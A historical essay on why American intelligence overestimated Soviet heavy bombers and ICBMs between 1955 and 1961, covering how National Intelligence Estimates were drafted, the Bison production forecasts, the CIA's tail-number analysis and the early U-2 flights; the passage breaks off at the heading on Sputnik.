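# The bomber gap and the missile gap: why American estimates of Soviet forces ran too high, 1955–1961

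## Early Soviet surprises and how American estimates were made

The bomber gap and the missile gap were supposed Soviet leads in long-range nuclear weapons. Many Americans feared them between 1955 and 1961, but neither existed. The bomber gap concerned heavy bombers, aircraft able to reach the other superpower and return. From 1955 to 1957, American intelligence agencies projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 of them, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150. The missile gap concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one superpower to the other. In December 1957, the agencies thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 in place by mid-1961, but it had four by then. These figures come from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's work on the subject.

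Both gaps were based on forecasts of Soviet forces, not on a comparison of weapons that both sides already had. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* defines the missile gap as the difference between the American ICBM force as then programmed and the Soviet force that the intelligence agencies expected. Officials in Washington could find the planned American force in their own budget, but they had to estimate the future Soviet force, so their fear of a gap was only as well founded as that estimate.

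### The bomb of 1949 and the stockpile of 1950

A few years earlier, American intelligence had underestimated Soviet progress. In July 1948 the director of the CIA, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Truman an *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. It gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a Soviet atomic bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

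*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the analysts arrived at 1953 as the date for the first Soviet bomb. In October 1946, with almost no information, they had estimated a range from 1950 to 1953. Further study pushed them towards the later end, which made the estimate more precise but less accurate, and they repeated mid-1953 in a report sent out five days before the test. Burr (2009) found in the declassified papers that they gave the same date again on 20 September. By then an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska had collected radioactive debris from the explosion, and Truman told the public on 23 September.

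The error came mainly from misjudging the Soviet uranium supply. The Soviet Union had no known source of high-grade ore and the Western powers had bought up what was available elsewhere, so the analysts concluded that a shortage would hold the programme back. They also based their timetable on the American wartime project. Evidence of a larger uranium supply did reach them. A chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of it a month. But pre-war geological surveys implied that the Soviets could not have so much ore, and the analysts believed the surveys. Steury notes that by 1946 Soviet miners were working deposits in the Urals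 of which Western intelligence had no direct evidence.

Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the estimate had been off by only a few months. That was roughly true counting from the earliest date he had given Truman, but the error was nearly four years counting from the most probable date. Senator Eugene Milliken, a committee member, called it a "very bad mis-estimate". When the government broke up the CIA office responsible in late 1950, critics put its misjudgment of the Soviet bomb first among its specific failures. The office's standing had also suffered because it failed to foresee the outbreak of the Korean War that June.

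The estimates now rose. In April 1950 the agencies agreed on a forecast of 200 Soviet atomic bombs by mid-1954. NSC 68, a policy paper calling for a very large rise in military spending, used that number to mark 1954 as a year of special danger. By November the agencies had raised the forecast to 245. A CIA memorandum of August 1950 estimated that the Soviet Union already had 25 bombs it could use against the United States. Garthoff writes that the Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons that year. Burr estimates that it had a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity only in 1953.

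In twelve months, American analysts went from estimating that the Soviets would most probably have no bomb before 1953 to estimating that they already had 25. Some upward revision was clearly justified. The test had shown that the Soviets could make plutonium and a working weapon, but not how many weapons they had assembled since. The August figure may therefore be an early example of what later sections call an overcorrection, a change of estimate after a surprise that goes further than the new evidence supports. The surprise may not be the only explanation, because the CIA wrote the memorandum two months into the Korean War, when there were other reasons for alarm. The forecast of 200, however, came before that war.

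American intelligence agencies also became more pessimistic about what the Soviets would do with the bombs. In April 1950, the CIA had argued that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. The intelligence offices of the armed services and the State Department all dissented, and within two months the CIA gave way. A second technical surprise followed in August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon only nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the timing shocked the United States, as the timing of the first Soviet atomic test had.

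### Why the numbers mattered

The United States relied on deterrence, the threat that any attack would bring nuclear retaliation. In the 1950s most of the forces for that retaliation belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command that held the nuclear bombers and, later, the land-based missiles. Its aircraft stood on a limited number of bases with little protection against nuclear attack. The Soviet Union therefore needed only enough weapons to hit those bases before the bombers left, not a bomber force as large as SAC's.

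In the summer of 1951, the Air Staff put this problem to RAND, a research corporation that did much of its work for the Air Force. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, compared choices of bases partly by how many bombers SAC would probably lose on the ground. Radar was a partial remedy against Soviet bombers, since it might give enough warning to get aircraft away, but there was hardly any remedy against missiles. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, from February 1954, estimated that radars near the target would give two and a half to three minutes' warning of a missile. It concluded that "a rather modest total" of ICBMs would defeat every measure that the Air Force had planned and RAND had recommended.

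A hypothetical example shows why the size of that total mattered. Suppose SAC had 50 bases and each missile had an even chance of destroying the base it was aimed at. Fifty missiles, one to a base, would leave about 25 bases standing. Two hundred missiles, four to a base, would leave about three. The American deterrent might therefore be safe against a small Soviet force but not a medium-sized one, and an error of one or two hundred missiles in an intelligence forecast could change the conclusion about whether it was safe.

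Medium bombers, which the Soviet Union had in large numbers, could not reach most American targets and return without refuelling in the air. In October 1949, Air Force intelligence thought the Soviet Tu-4 could make the round trip only to targets in the north-western United States. A fleet of heavy bombers would put the rest of the country within range.

President Eisenhower took the danger of surprise attack seriously, and in July 1954 he asked a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study how to prevent one and how to learn more about Soviet intentions and capabilities (Marchio, *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*). Two years later RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956) listed 50 measures to give SAC more warning and help it survive. Air Force Magazine (1961) reported that by September 1961 a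 third of SAC's combat-ready strike force was ready to go to war within fifteen minutes, still several times as long as the warning RAND had assumed.

### How a National Intelligence Estimate was made

The forecasts of Soviet bombers and missiles appeared in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the agreed written judgments of all the American intelligence agencies. General Walter Bedell Smith, who took over the CIA in October 1950, created its Office of National Estimates to draft them. Sherman Kent, a historian, ran the office from 1952.

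The office sent the other agencies a list of questions. Its staff wrote a draft from their written replies, and a board of senior officers reworked it. Agency representatives then went through the text paragraph by paragraph. Finally, the director of central intelligence, who headed the CIA and presided over the other agencies, took the paper to a committee of the intelligence chiefs. The paper was formally his, and the chiefs could not outvote him. He could not make them agree, however, and a chief who still objected recorded his own view in a footnote. An ordinary NIE took six to eight weeks. The big papers on Soviet forces often took six to eight months and had to be ready by November or December to fit the budget cycle.

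From 1954 to 1960 the agencies also produced a comprehensive annual estimate of the Soviet Union that looked five years ahead. Aircraft production could change a lot in five years, and missile production even more. Most of the weapons forecast for the final year did not yet exist, so analysts could not count them.

The wording of estimates was also ambiguous. In 1951 the estimators wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When Kent asked the members of his own board what odds they had meant, one said 80 per cent, another said 20, and the others gave figures in between.

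### Who counted the Soviet forces

At first the CIA could contribute little to the draft on military questions. National Security Council directives confined its research to economic and scientific subjects and left military intelligence to the armed services, as Bird and Bird explain in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Air Force officers made the estimates of the Soviet air force, and naval officers made those of the Soviet navy. The CIA's drafters could question a figure or soften it, but for most of the 1950s they worked from what the services gave them.

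Each service was thus estimating the foreign forces that justified its own budget. Bird and Bird find it unsurprising that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to gain by them, and the missile estimates support this. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, its rivals for the same money, gave the lowest. But self-interest does not explain every error. Garthoff lists the main errors of the decade, most of which began with the services. The estimates were too high for Soviet submarines and aircraft carriers, but too low for medium bombers from 1954 to 1957 and for the size of the Soviet army in the early 1950s. An air force and an army intent only on inflating the threat would be unlikely to have made those two underestimates.

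The arrangement did ensure that few outsiders checked the figures. A late example is the number of men in the Soviet forces. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced a cut of one-third from a stated strength of 3,624,000. The figure in the current NIE was 4,325,000. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, ordered a fresh estimate, and the services submitted figures that added up to even more than before. This time CIA analysts pressed the services to justify their claims in detail, and in many cases the services could not. The special estimate of May 1960, in which all the services concurred, found Khrushchev's figure "substantially correct".

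### Secrecy and the two kinds of estimate

Estimates were hard to check because little information left the Soviet Union. Foreigners could not enter most of the country, and Soviet citizens who talked to them risked the attention of the secret police. By March 1948, according to Steury, CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out. For most of the 1950s, Western services had no lasting source with access to the missile programme. They questioned émigrés and German scientists who had returned from Soviet laboratories, and from the mid-1950s they tracked missile tests by radar from Turkey.

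Sources of this kind could show that a weapon existed, but they were much worse at showing that it did not exist in numbers. For that the agencies needed negative evidence, the failure to find something that a search should have found if it were there. Such evidence is only as good as the search. An analyst who found no missile sites in photographs of a small part of the Soviet Union learned little about the rest. Bird and Bird regard this as the real problem of the missile gap. The agencies could not begin to solve it until Corona, the first American photographic reconnaissance satellite programme, returned its first film in August 1960.

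American analysts had to choose between two kinds of forecast. A capability estimate is a forecast of what a rival could build at full effort, given its factories, materials and skills. A probable estimate is a forecast of what the rival is likely to build, so analysts must judge what its leaders want. For the Bison, the Western name for the Myasishchev M-4 jet heavy bomber, a capability estimate required analysts to assess Soviet aircraft plants. For a probable estimate, they had to judge how many of the bombers Soviet planners thought they needed, and they had almost no evidence of that. The same was true for the R-7, the first Soviet ICBM, which American documents call the SS-6.

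A capability estimate can be sound even if the weapons never appear, but the terminology of intelligence analysis made it easy to misread one as a prediction. Kent complained in 1955, in an essay reprinted in the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates Collected Essays*, that his colleagues used "capability" for three different things: a feasible course of action, raw strength, and a talent or ability. In the early estimates of Soviet capacity to attack the United States, Garthoff notes, the drafters assumed the worst case, usually placed the danger one and a half to two years ahead, and kept it that far ahead as the years passed.

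When analysts estimated the number of Soviet ICBMs, they generally counted launchers, the pads or silos from which missiles are fired, because a missile without a launcher was no immediate threat. They dated the start of a force from its initial operational capability, the point at which a first small group of weapons was ready for use. For ICBMs, they set the size of that group at ten. The Soviet force had four launchers in 1961, so it had not yet reached initial operational capability.

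## The bomber estimates and their collapse, 1954–1958

In 1954 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to acquire jet heavy bombers slowly. The Soviet air force had spent the Second World War mainly supporting ground troops, and its longest-range aircraft, the Tu-4, was a copy of the American B-29. Analysts assumed that Soviet designers would follow the American sequence, moving from the Tu-4 to a very large propeller aircraft like the B-36, and only then to a jet like the new B-52. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a 1954 National Intelligence Estimate projected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In 1956 the agencies forecast about 800 heavy bombers, including both jets and turboprops, by mid-1960.

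### What the attachés saw over Moscow

The Soviet government showed its new aircraft in Moscow on May Day and on Aviation Day in July. American air attachés, the Air Force officers at the embassy, watched the displays and the rehearsals for them. They first saw the Bison in the spring of 1954. According to a chapter of Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), reprinted by Bird and Bird, the attachés watched a rehearsal that April and reported at least twelve Bisons in the air, perhaps twenty. Air Force Intelligence concluded that 25 to 40 had already left the production line.

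The April 1954 date is doubtful. The first Bison prototype did not fly until January 1953, and the factory began production later in 1954, so there were almost certainly fewer than a dozen Bisons that April. According to the CIA history, the aircraft first appeared at the 1954 May Day parade and came off the line in small numbers the following year. The large sighting probably dates from the spring of 1955.

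On Aviation Day, 13 July 1955, the attachés counted 28 Bisons flying past in successive groups of ten, nine and nine. They also saw three of another new heavy bomber, the turboprop Tupolev Tu-95, which Western officers called the Bear. Because some of any air force's bombers are always under repair or otherwise unavailable, Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many Bisons as they had flown, or some 56. That was a high figure for an aircraft in its first year or so of production, so the doubling also raised the estimate of the production rate, which mattered more for a forecast than the size of the existing fleet.

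Many later accounts explain the 28 as a trick in which the same aircraft flew past, circled out of sight and flew past again. The CIA history accepts a version of this with ten aircraft, probably the entire fleet at the time. Kaplan, more cautiously, notes that some intelligence analysts suggested the idea years afterwards and that nobody has confirmed it. The accounts also disagree about how many aircraft took part. Production figures do suggest that 28 is too high. The factory built only 34 of the original Bison, including prototypes, before changing to an improved model, and most of those would have had to be finished by July 1955 for 28 to be flying. The story of the circling bombers is therefore plausible, but the attachés could also have miscounted.

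Observers got a better count nine months later, on 26 April 1956, when they saw at least 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957) assessed whether the Soviets might be feeding American intelligence false evidence. In this special estimate, the agencies cited the sighting as proof, "beyond possibility of hoax", that the Soviet Union had at least that many of the bombers.

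Accounts differ on how much the air show contributed to the bomber gap. According to the CIA history, it set off the overestimates, and the timing fits, since the forecasts rose steeply afterward. Kaplan thinks the attachés' reports only seemed to confirm a calculation based on other data. The arithmetic partly supports Kaplan, because even if all 28 aircraft were real and there were 28 more on the ground, the Soviet Union had only 56 Bisons. To forecast several hundred, analysts had to make assumptions about the factory and about what Soviet leaders wanted.

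### From one factory to several hundred bombers

All the Bisons came from one plant, at Fili in Moscow. Americans could not go inside, but they could watch and listen from nearby. New bombers took off from the plant's runway, flew to a military airfield not far away and never returned, so observers could count finished aircraft by counting take-offs. This was unusually good access for the Soviet Union in the 1950s. The estimate was weak because of what Air Force analysts added to these observations. Kaplan describes their method, which went roughly as follows.

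Analysts first worked out the floor space of the Moscow bomber plant from German wartime aerial photographs that American forces had captured. Attachés reported any new annexes. The analysts then estimated how many bombers a plant of that size could make if its managers used the space as efficiently as possible.

Next they applied a learning curve, which American aircraft companies had devised from their own experience. Workers spend less time on each aircraft as they build more. On a typical curve for the period, each doubling of the total built cuts the labour per aircraft by a fifth. The 64th aircraft comes six doublings after the first, so it needs about 26 per cent (0.8⁶) of the labour the first one took. A factory with a constant workforce would by then finish aircraft almost four times as fast as at the start.

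The analysts also assumed that Fili worked two shifts, and that by the time it reached the top of its learning curve, the Soviets would have built a second plant to make more Bisons. No second plant existed when they made the estimate.

Each assumption multiplied the result of the one before. The figures in the following table are invented, but they show how quickly the total can grow over a five-year forecast.

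| Assumption | Effect | Bombers after five years |
|---|---|---|
| One plant, one shift, two bombers a month | starting point | 120 |
| Learning doubles the average rate | × 2 | 240 |
| A second shift doubles it again | × 2 | 480 |
| A second plant of equal output works for half the period | × 1.5 | 720 |

In this example, an observer outside the plant could check only the first row. If the second shift never started, the total would fall from 720 to 360, and if none of the additions came true, it would fall to 120. Smaller errors also compound. An analyst who set the starting rate and each of the three multipliers a quarter too high would get a total about 2.4 times the correct one, although no single figure would look unreasonable to a colleague.

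The Air Force's factory calculation indicated that the Soviets could build about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s. The number also seemed right to the analysts because American studies of targets in the United States had concluded that the Soviets would need about that many to destroy the bases, cities and industries they were expected to attack.

This agreement was weaker confirmation than it appeared, because the two lines of reasoning were not independent. The target studies began from an American belief about Soviet aims, and an analyst who already expected the Soviets to want 500 bombers had good reason to expect a second shift and a second plant. Kaplan argues that analysts accepted evidence that fitted the assumed aim and discounted the rest.

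The agencies acknowledged some of this at the time. In March 1956 they completed the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), an NIE that looked ahead to mid-1959. In the foreword they wrote that their evidence was incomplete and "sometimes even fragmentary", so they had also relied on judgments of how Soviet leaders might see their future needs. The agencies believed that Soviet leaders would consider it essential to be able to attack American nuclear forces, and would have to rely mainly on aircraft for this until the end of the decade. They therefore expected the Soviets to put substantial effort into building long-range bombers.

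The foreword also blurred the distinction between a capability estimate and a probable estimate, so a reader could take the paper's figures as either an upper limit or a prediction. The agencies wrote that the Soviet Union could acquire, and was likely to acquire, these forces by 1959, then added that they could not say so "with confidence". They listed a Soviet decision to concentrate on missiles instead among the developments that might make the figures wrong, and this is close to what happened.

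### The forecasts of 1955 to 1957

The projection of 700 to 800 heavy bombers covered both Bisons and Bears. In August 1956 the agencies expected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in operational units by mid-1957, and about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. In January 1957 they divided the 800 into 500 Bisons and 300 Bears. That is probably why some histories give the forecast as 500 and others as 800. According to Kaplan, the Air Force at one point predicted 600 to 800 Bisons alone.

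The head of Army intelligence did not concur in the January forecast. The other agencies repeated it in their May 1957 estimate on deception, but acknowledged that such a forecast had to depend "more on deduction and argument" than on tangible evidence. They had no direct knowledge of any Soviet plan to build 800 heavy bombers.

That estimate sets out the argument behind the forecast unusually clearly. The agencies considered whether the Soviets might be keeping a small, slow bomber programme going so that Americans would expect a big force later. They could not disprove this, but judged it unlikely on general principles. They reasoned that the Soviets needed a powerful intercontinental force, that for some years only manned bombers could provide it, and that the Soviets would therefore build heavy bombers. They added that their confidence was only as good as their general understanding of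 Soviet leaders, and that they could not rule out "self-deception".

American analysts were right to doubt that a Soviet hoax explained their figures for current bombers. They pointed out that the latest evidence had led them to lower their count, and that the Soviets could easily have withheld or altered much of that evidence if they had wanted the count to stay high. The forecast for 1960 did not require a hoax either, because reasoning from what the Soviets needed would have given much the same forecast without any false evidence.

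The agencies made a similar error about tankers, the aircraft that refuel bombers in flight. With enough tankers, the Soviet Union could have used some of its medium bombers for intercontinental attacks. Garthoff writes that in 1954 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 850 tankers by 1959, although its air force had no experience of refuelling in the air. In 1956 they still expected 350 to 400 by 1960–61, but the Soviet Union acquired about 70.

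The tanker forecast is useful for judging the causes of the bomber gap because it was not based on an air show. The agencies made their highest tanker forecast the year before Aviation Day 1955, without having seen a tanker fleet. Like the forecast of 800 bombers, it depended on the belief that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to strike the United States as soon as they could, by any means available.

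### The air power hearings of 1956

The estimates were secret, but their main conclusions soon reached Congress and the press. In early 1956 General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, testified to senators that Bisons already outnumbered American B-52s. He added that the Soviet Union could keep that lead for some time if production went as the Air Force predicted.

Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator from Missouri, had been secretary of the Air Force under Truman and was a leading critic of Eisenhower's defence budgets. From April to July 1956 he chaired Senate hearings on American air power. General Curtis LeMay, the commander of SAC, testified that on existing plans the Soviet Union would have the stronger long-range bomber force by 1958–60. Eisenhower and his secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, considered the American programme adequate, but Congress gave the Air Force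 about $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested for the coming fiscal year, most of it for aircraft.

When the hearings began, the Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons. In the NIE of August 1956, after Congress had voted the money, the agencies estimated that only about 40 had been built by 1 July, but they still forecast about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960.

Members of Congress could not easily judge the forecast themselves. They heard it from senior officers, who could not discuss intelligence methods in public and whose service would receive the money.

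### The missing tail numbers

The first effective challenge to the bomber estimates came from CIA economists, who had no formal authority to estimate the size of the Soviet air force. But they were responsible for estimating Soviet military spending, which required knowing what the Soviet Union was buying. Ed Proctor, who headed the work, used this need to obtain the data on bombers. His staff knew from studying other Soviet industries that factory markings could show when a plant had made an item and its place in a series.

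The attachés had been photographing the Bisons around Fili through long lenses, and in a few of the pictures the economists could read a tail number. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The gaps suggested that Fili built its bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, and started numbering each batch at the next multiple of ten.

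Someone who saw Bisons numbered 10 and 34, and thought the series was continuous, would conclude that the factory had built 25 aircraft, counting those two. If the factory used only the first five numbers in each block of ten, it had built 15. Over a long production run, the true total would be half the estimate.

The missing tail numbers were evidence that the aircraft did not exist, because they were unlikely to have escaped the camera by chance. Suppose that Fili was building batches of ten and that an attaché was equally likely to photograph any aircraft in a batch. The chance that one photograph would show a tail number from the first half of a batch is one in two. The chance that two photographs would both do so is one in four. For ten different aircraft it is 1 in 1,024, and for twenty it is less than one in a million.

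These figures slightly understate the case because the fleet was small. If there were 40 Bisons, 20 from each half of their batches, each first-half aircraft photographed would leave fewer first-half aircraft to photograph. The chance that ten different aircraft would all come from the first half would be about 1 in 4,600.

Ten sightings, all in the first half, should have persuaded even an analyst who started out 95 per cent sure of batches of ten, which is odds of 19 to 1. Such sightings are about 1,024 times as likely if the batches are of five as if they are of ten, so the analyst should then have put the odds at about 54 to 1 in favour of five.

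According to Kaplan, Air Force officers gave three answers. They said that the sample was too small and that batches of ten fitted everything else they knew, including the floor space at Fili and the 28 aircraft over Moscow in July 1955. They also pointed out that the CIA had only an absence of evidence.

The complaint that the sample was too small would have been reasonable if the economists had read only a handful of tail numbers. With five aircraft, the chance of finding all of them in the first half of a batch is 1 in 32, which is suggestive but not enough to overturn an estimate. A better objection was that the photographs might not have been a representative sample. If the factory sent the second half of each batch somewhere attachés could not see, more photographs would have shown the same gap.

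But the economists had a second kind of marking, which indicated when the factory had made each aircraft. They found that the factory had taken about as long to get from bomber number 22 to number 24 as from 24 to 31. If it had used every number, it would have built two more aircraft in the first interval and seven in the second. If it had skipped from 24 to 30, it would have built two in each. The dates therefore supported the conclusion that the factory had skipped numbers, and made a hidden second half of each batch unlikely.

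The Air Force's other argument, that ten was consistent with everything else, depended on the assumptions in question. If Fili was producing half as many bombers as expected, it was probably not working two shifts at full capacity or near the top of its learning curve, and there was no reason to expect a second plant, so all the multipliers in the forecast had to come down. The air show was harder for the CIA to explain. Its economists suggested that it had been a fluke or that the Soviets had flown every Bison they owned, in which case the Air Force had been wrong to double the count.

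By 1957 Proctor's staff were sure that the NIE was wrong, and so were several members of the Office of National Estimates. Army intelligence took their side, which also suited the Army because it competed with the Air Force for money. Allen Dulles hesitated because the Air Force supplied nearly all the data on Soviet bombers and the economists had no experience with aircraft. Rejecting the NIE would also mean admitting that the CIA had endorsed several wrong estimates, and he had no replacement ready.

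Kent's office was in a similar position. The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), a memorandum its board wrote on 16 May, put the number of Bisons in Soviet units at 35 to 45 and the number of Bears at 30 to 40. The NIE of the previous August had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by then. The board wrote that the Soviet programme had "again lagged behind our estimates", and this put the forecast of 800 in doubt.

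The board nevertheless advised against an immediate correction. It had seen inconclusive signs that Bison production was at last increasing, and it expected much better evidence within a few months. It also did not want to revise one part of the annual estimate separately. It proposed asking the services for their bomber figures about a month earlier than usual, to leave more time for the argument. Twelve days later, on 28 May, the agencies issued the estimate on deception, which still included the forecast of 500 Bisons and 300 Bears.

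The first figure in the forecast had already proved much too high, although there was some sense in waiting for better evidence. The Soviet Union had between 65 and 85 heavy bombers in units, where the agencies had expected 220. To reach 800 three years later, it would have had to add at least 715, or about 20 a month. No one had observed anything at Fili or elsewhere that suggested such a rate.

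### What the U-2 flights showed

By then the CIA also had the U-2, a reconnaissance aircraft that flew at about 70,000 feet, higher than Soviet fighters could reach. It first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, and one of its tasks was to look for Bisons. A second flight the next day photographed the Fili plant and Ramenskoye, the airfield where the Soviets tested the bombers. After three more flights and a Soviet protest, Eisenhower stopped the programme on 10 July.

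The five flights had photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and interpreters found no Bisons at any of them, though the Air Force believed the Soviets had almost 100. In November 1956 the CIA began giving Congress lower figures for Bison production, but it could not reveal how it knew. Some members suspected that the Air Force had inflated the earlier figures to get more money, and others that the White House had ordered the new ones to hold spending down. Even inside the CIA, security officers let few people see the photographs, so many analysts who worked on Soviet bombers had to do without them.

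A different story about the early flights has become popular, in which a U-2 photographed many Bisons at a single airfield and analysts raised their estimate because they assumed that other bases held as many. The story goes back to Martin Knutson, one of the pilots. In an interview transcript held by the National Security Archive, he said that he had flown over the Engels airfield, found it full of Bisons, and believed at once that he had proved the existence of a bomber gap. He said it later turned out that he had photographed the whole Soviet fleet in one place.

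Knutson was describing what he thought in the cockpit. He did not claim that anyone in Washington multiplied his photograph by the number of Soviet bases, and he said that pilots knew very little about the purpose of their targets. Details of his account are also uncertain. He dated the flight to 1957, while later retellings put it on 9 July 1956. But none of the July 1956 flights went to Engels, which lies on the Volga, several hundred kilometres south-east of Moscow.

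A CIA memorandum from the following year casts more doubt on whether Engels had been photographed early on. In *Proposed AQUATONE Coverage of Soviet Long Range Aviation Capabilities*, dated 30 October 1957, officials asked for permission to send the U-2 over a list of bomber bases that included Engels. AQUATONE was the code name of the U-2 project. The officials might have wanted a second look at a base they had already photographed, but they also wrote that hard facts about the Bear and Bison forces were "extremely sparse", which would be strange if they had a picture of the entire Bison fleet.

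The record of the estimates is the strongest reason to reject the popular version, because it shows no increase that an Engels photograph could explain. The agencies were already forecasting about 800 heavy bombers in August 1956, within weeks of the first flights and before the interpreters had finished with the film. They repeated that figure in January 1957 and only lowered it after that.

The October memorandum is also a reason not to give the U-2 too much credit. Sixteen months after the first flights, officials still lacked satisfactory coverage of six important bomber bases and of the aircraft plants at Kuibyshev and Kazan, although Knutson, like many later writers, believed that the early flights had proved there was no bomber gap. Empty runways at nine bases were good evidence against a force of 100 Bisons in 1956, but they could not show what the Soviets would build by 1960. Garthoff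 attributes the correction of the estimates to the U-2 together with the CIA's study of Soviet aircraft factories and other technical intelligence, and says it was completed in 1958.

### The forecast comes down

The agencies gave up the forecast of 800 bombers in two stages. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son for White House staff secretary Andrew Goodpaster, compares the annual NIEs of 1957 and 1958. The following figures for 1960 add the earlier forecasts to that comparison.

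| Date of estimate | Soviet force forecast for 1960 |
|---|---|
| August 1956 | about 800 heavy bombers |
| January 1957 | 500 Bisons and 300 Bears |
| November 1957 | 400–600 heavy bombers and tankers |
| 1958 | 100–200 heavy bombers and tankers |

The forecasts fell by more than the table suggests, because only the two later ones include tankers. The services disagreed about the November 1957 figures. The Air Force wanted the range of 400 to 600 to cover bombers alone, with any tankers counted in addition. The Army and the Joint Staff thought the figures too high. The Navy thought the lower limit, 400, was correct, but even that turned out to be well above the real number.

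Kaplan credits Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957, with ending the quarrel. Until then, he argues, nobody could accept the CIA's figures without asking whether the Soviets wanted a large intercontinental force. Once the Soviets had shown that they had a rocket powerful enough to reach the United States, analysts could believe that they still wanted such a force but had decided to build it with missiles instead of bombers. The Air Force could give up its bomber estimate and still argue that the Soviets were a threat, and the figure of 500 soon reappeared in a forecast of missiles.

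The dates only partly support this. Five months before Sputnik, Kent's board already doubted the forecast of 800 bombers because of what it knew about deliveries to Soviet units. In November, after the launch, the agencies still projected a large force of 400 to 600 aircraft. They made the larger proportional cut during 1958, when they also wrote two special estimates on Soviet long-range bombers. Sputnik probably made the cut easier to accept, but evidence for the cut had been accumulating for at least a year.

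Sputnik may also have affected how the agencies explained their mistake. In the 1958 NIE, as John Eisenhower summarised it, they concluded that the Soviets had probably decided "within the last year or so" against a rapid build-up with their present heavy bombers. On that view, the earlier forecasts had been reasonable until Soviet leaders changed their plans. The CIA history gives an explanation less favourable to the agencies, that the Soviets never showed as much interest in heavy bombers as the West had assumed.

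### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet force never exceeded 150 heavy bombers, about a fifth of the forecast, plus another 50 fitted out as tankers. According to the CIA history, the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and had taken about half of them out of service as bombers by the end of the 1960s. Many became tankers. The Bear was more successful, and about 100 stayed in service throughout the Cold War. American analysts had forecast that the future force would have more Bisons than Bears.

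The Soviet Union built few Bisons partly because the aircraft's range was too short. Soviet planners had asked for 12,000 kilometres, and the first version flew about 9,500. Moscow is roughly 7,800 kilometres from Washington each way. Even from Arctic bases, which would have shortened the trip, the Bison could not have attacked many of the most important American targets and returned without refuelling. It barely met the usual definition of a heavy bomber. The improved version flew further, but not far enough to be a satisfactory weapon against the whole of the United States.

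American analysts had seen a large four-engined jet and credited it with nearly the capabilities of the B-52. The argument from Soviet needs was therefore weaker than they realized, because even if Soviet leaders had wanted 500 intercontinental bombers, they had little reason to build 500 of an aircraft that could not make the round trip to the United States. They could keep a small number, work on a better model and put their money into missiles. Estimates based on factory space could not reveal this choice, because the factory would be the same size either way.

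Over the same years, the agencies underestimated Soviet medium bombers, chiefly the Tu-16, a twin-engined jet that Western officers called the Badger. In May 1957, in the same memorandum that cast doubt on the heavy bomber forecast, the CIA's board of estimates noted that Badger production was continuing at a high rate. It warned that within a year or so the Soviets might have considerably more than the 700 jet medium bombers the agencies had expected. The Soviet aircraft industry was building jet bombers by the hundred, but most were suited to targets in Europe and Asia.

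## Sputnik, the R-7 and the forecast of 500 missiles, 1957–1958

In March 1957, while still forecasting 800 Soviet heavy bombers, the American agencies completed a separate missile estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957). They had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was developing an ICBM, but they thought it probably was, and that a first unit could have prototype missiles ready for use in 1960 or 1961. The timing was nearly right, since the first R-7 launch pad built for military use came into service around the beginning of 1960.

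In the foreword, the agencies admitted that "positive intelligence is minimal" in this field. They had based their estimate on what Soviet forces would need, what Soviet engineers could design and what Soviet industry could make. They knew a fair amount about the shorter-range missiles. German engineers working in the Soviet Union after the war had raised the thrust of the V-2 rocket's motor from 25 tons to 35, and the agencies believed that a motor with 100 tons of thrust had followed by 1953. The Soviet Union had tested missiles for years at Kapustin Yar, near Stalingrad, and could probably have put one with a range of 700 nautical miles (1,300 kilometres) into service in 1956. An ICBM seemed the logical end of this series.

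In an annex, the agencies sketched a missile force that the Soviet Union might build over the next ten years. It included about 1,000 ICBMs, to be produced between 1960 and 1965 and spread over 100 launching sites. The year-by-year table appears to show 100 in the stockpile at the end of 1960, 300 at the end of 1961 and 500 at the end of 1962. The agencies called this programme only "feasible and reasonable" and warned against taking it as the most likely one. ICBMs accounted for about 8 per cent of its cost and air defence missiles for about 70 per cent. Air Force intelligence objected only to the numbers for certain short-range missiles, which it thought too high.

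### Sputnik and the warnings

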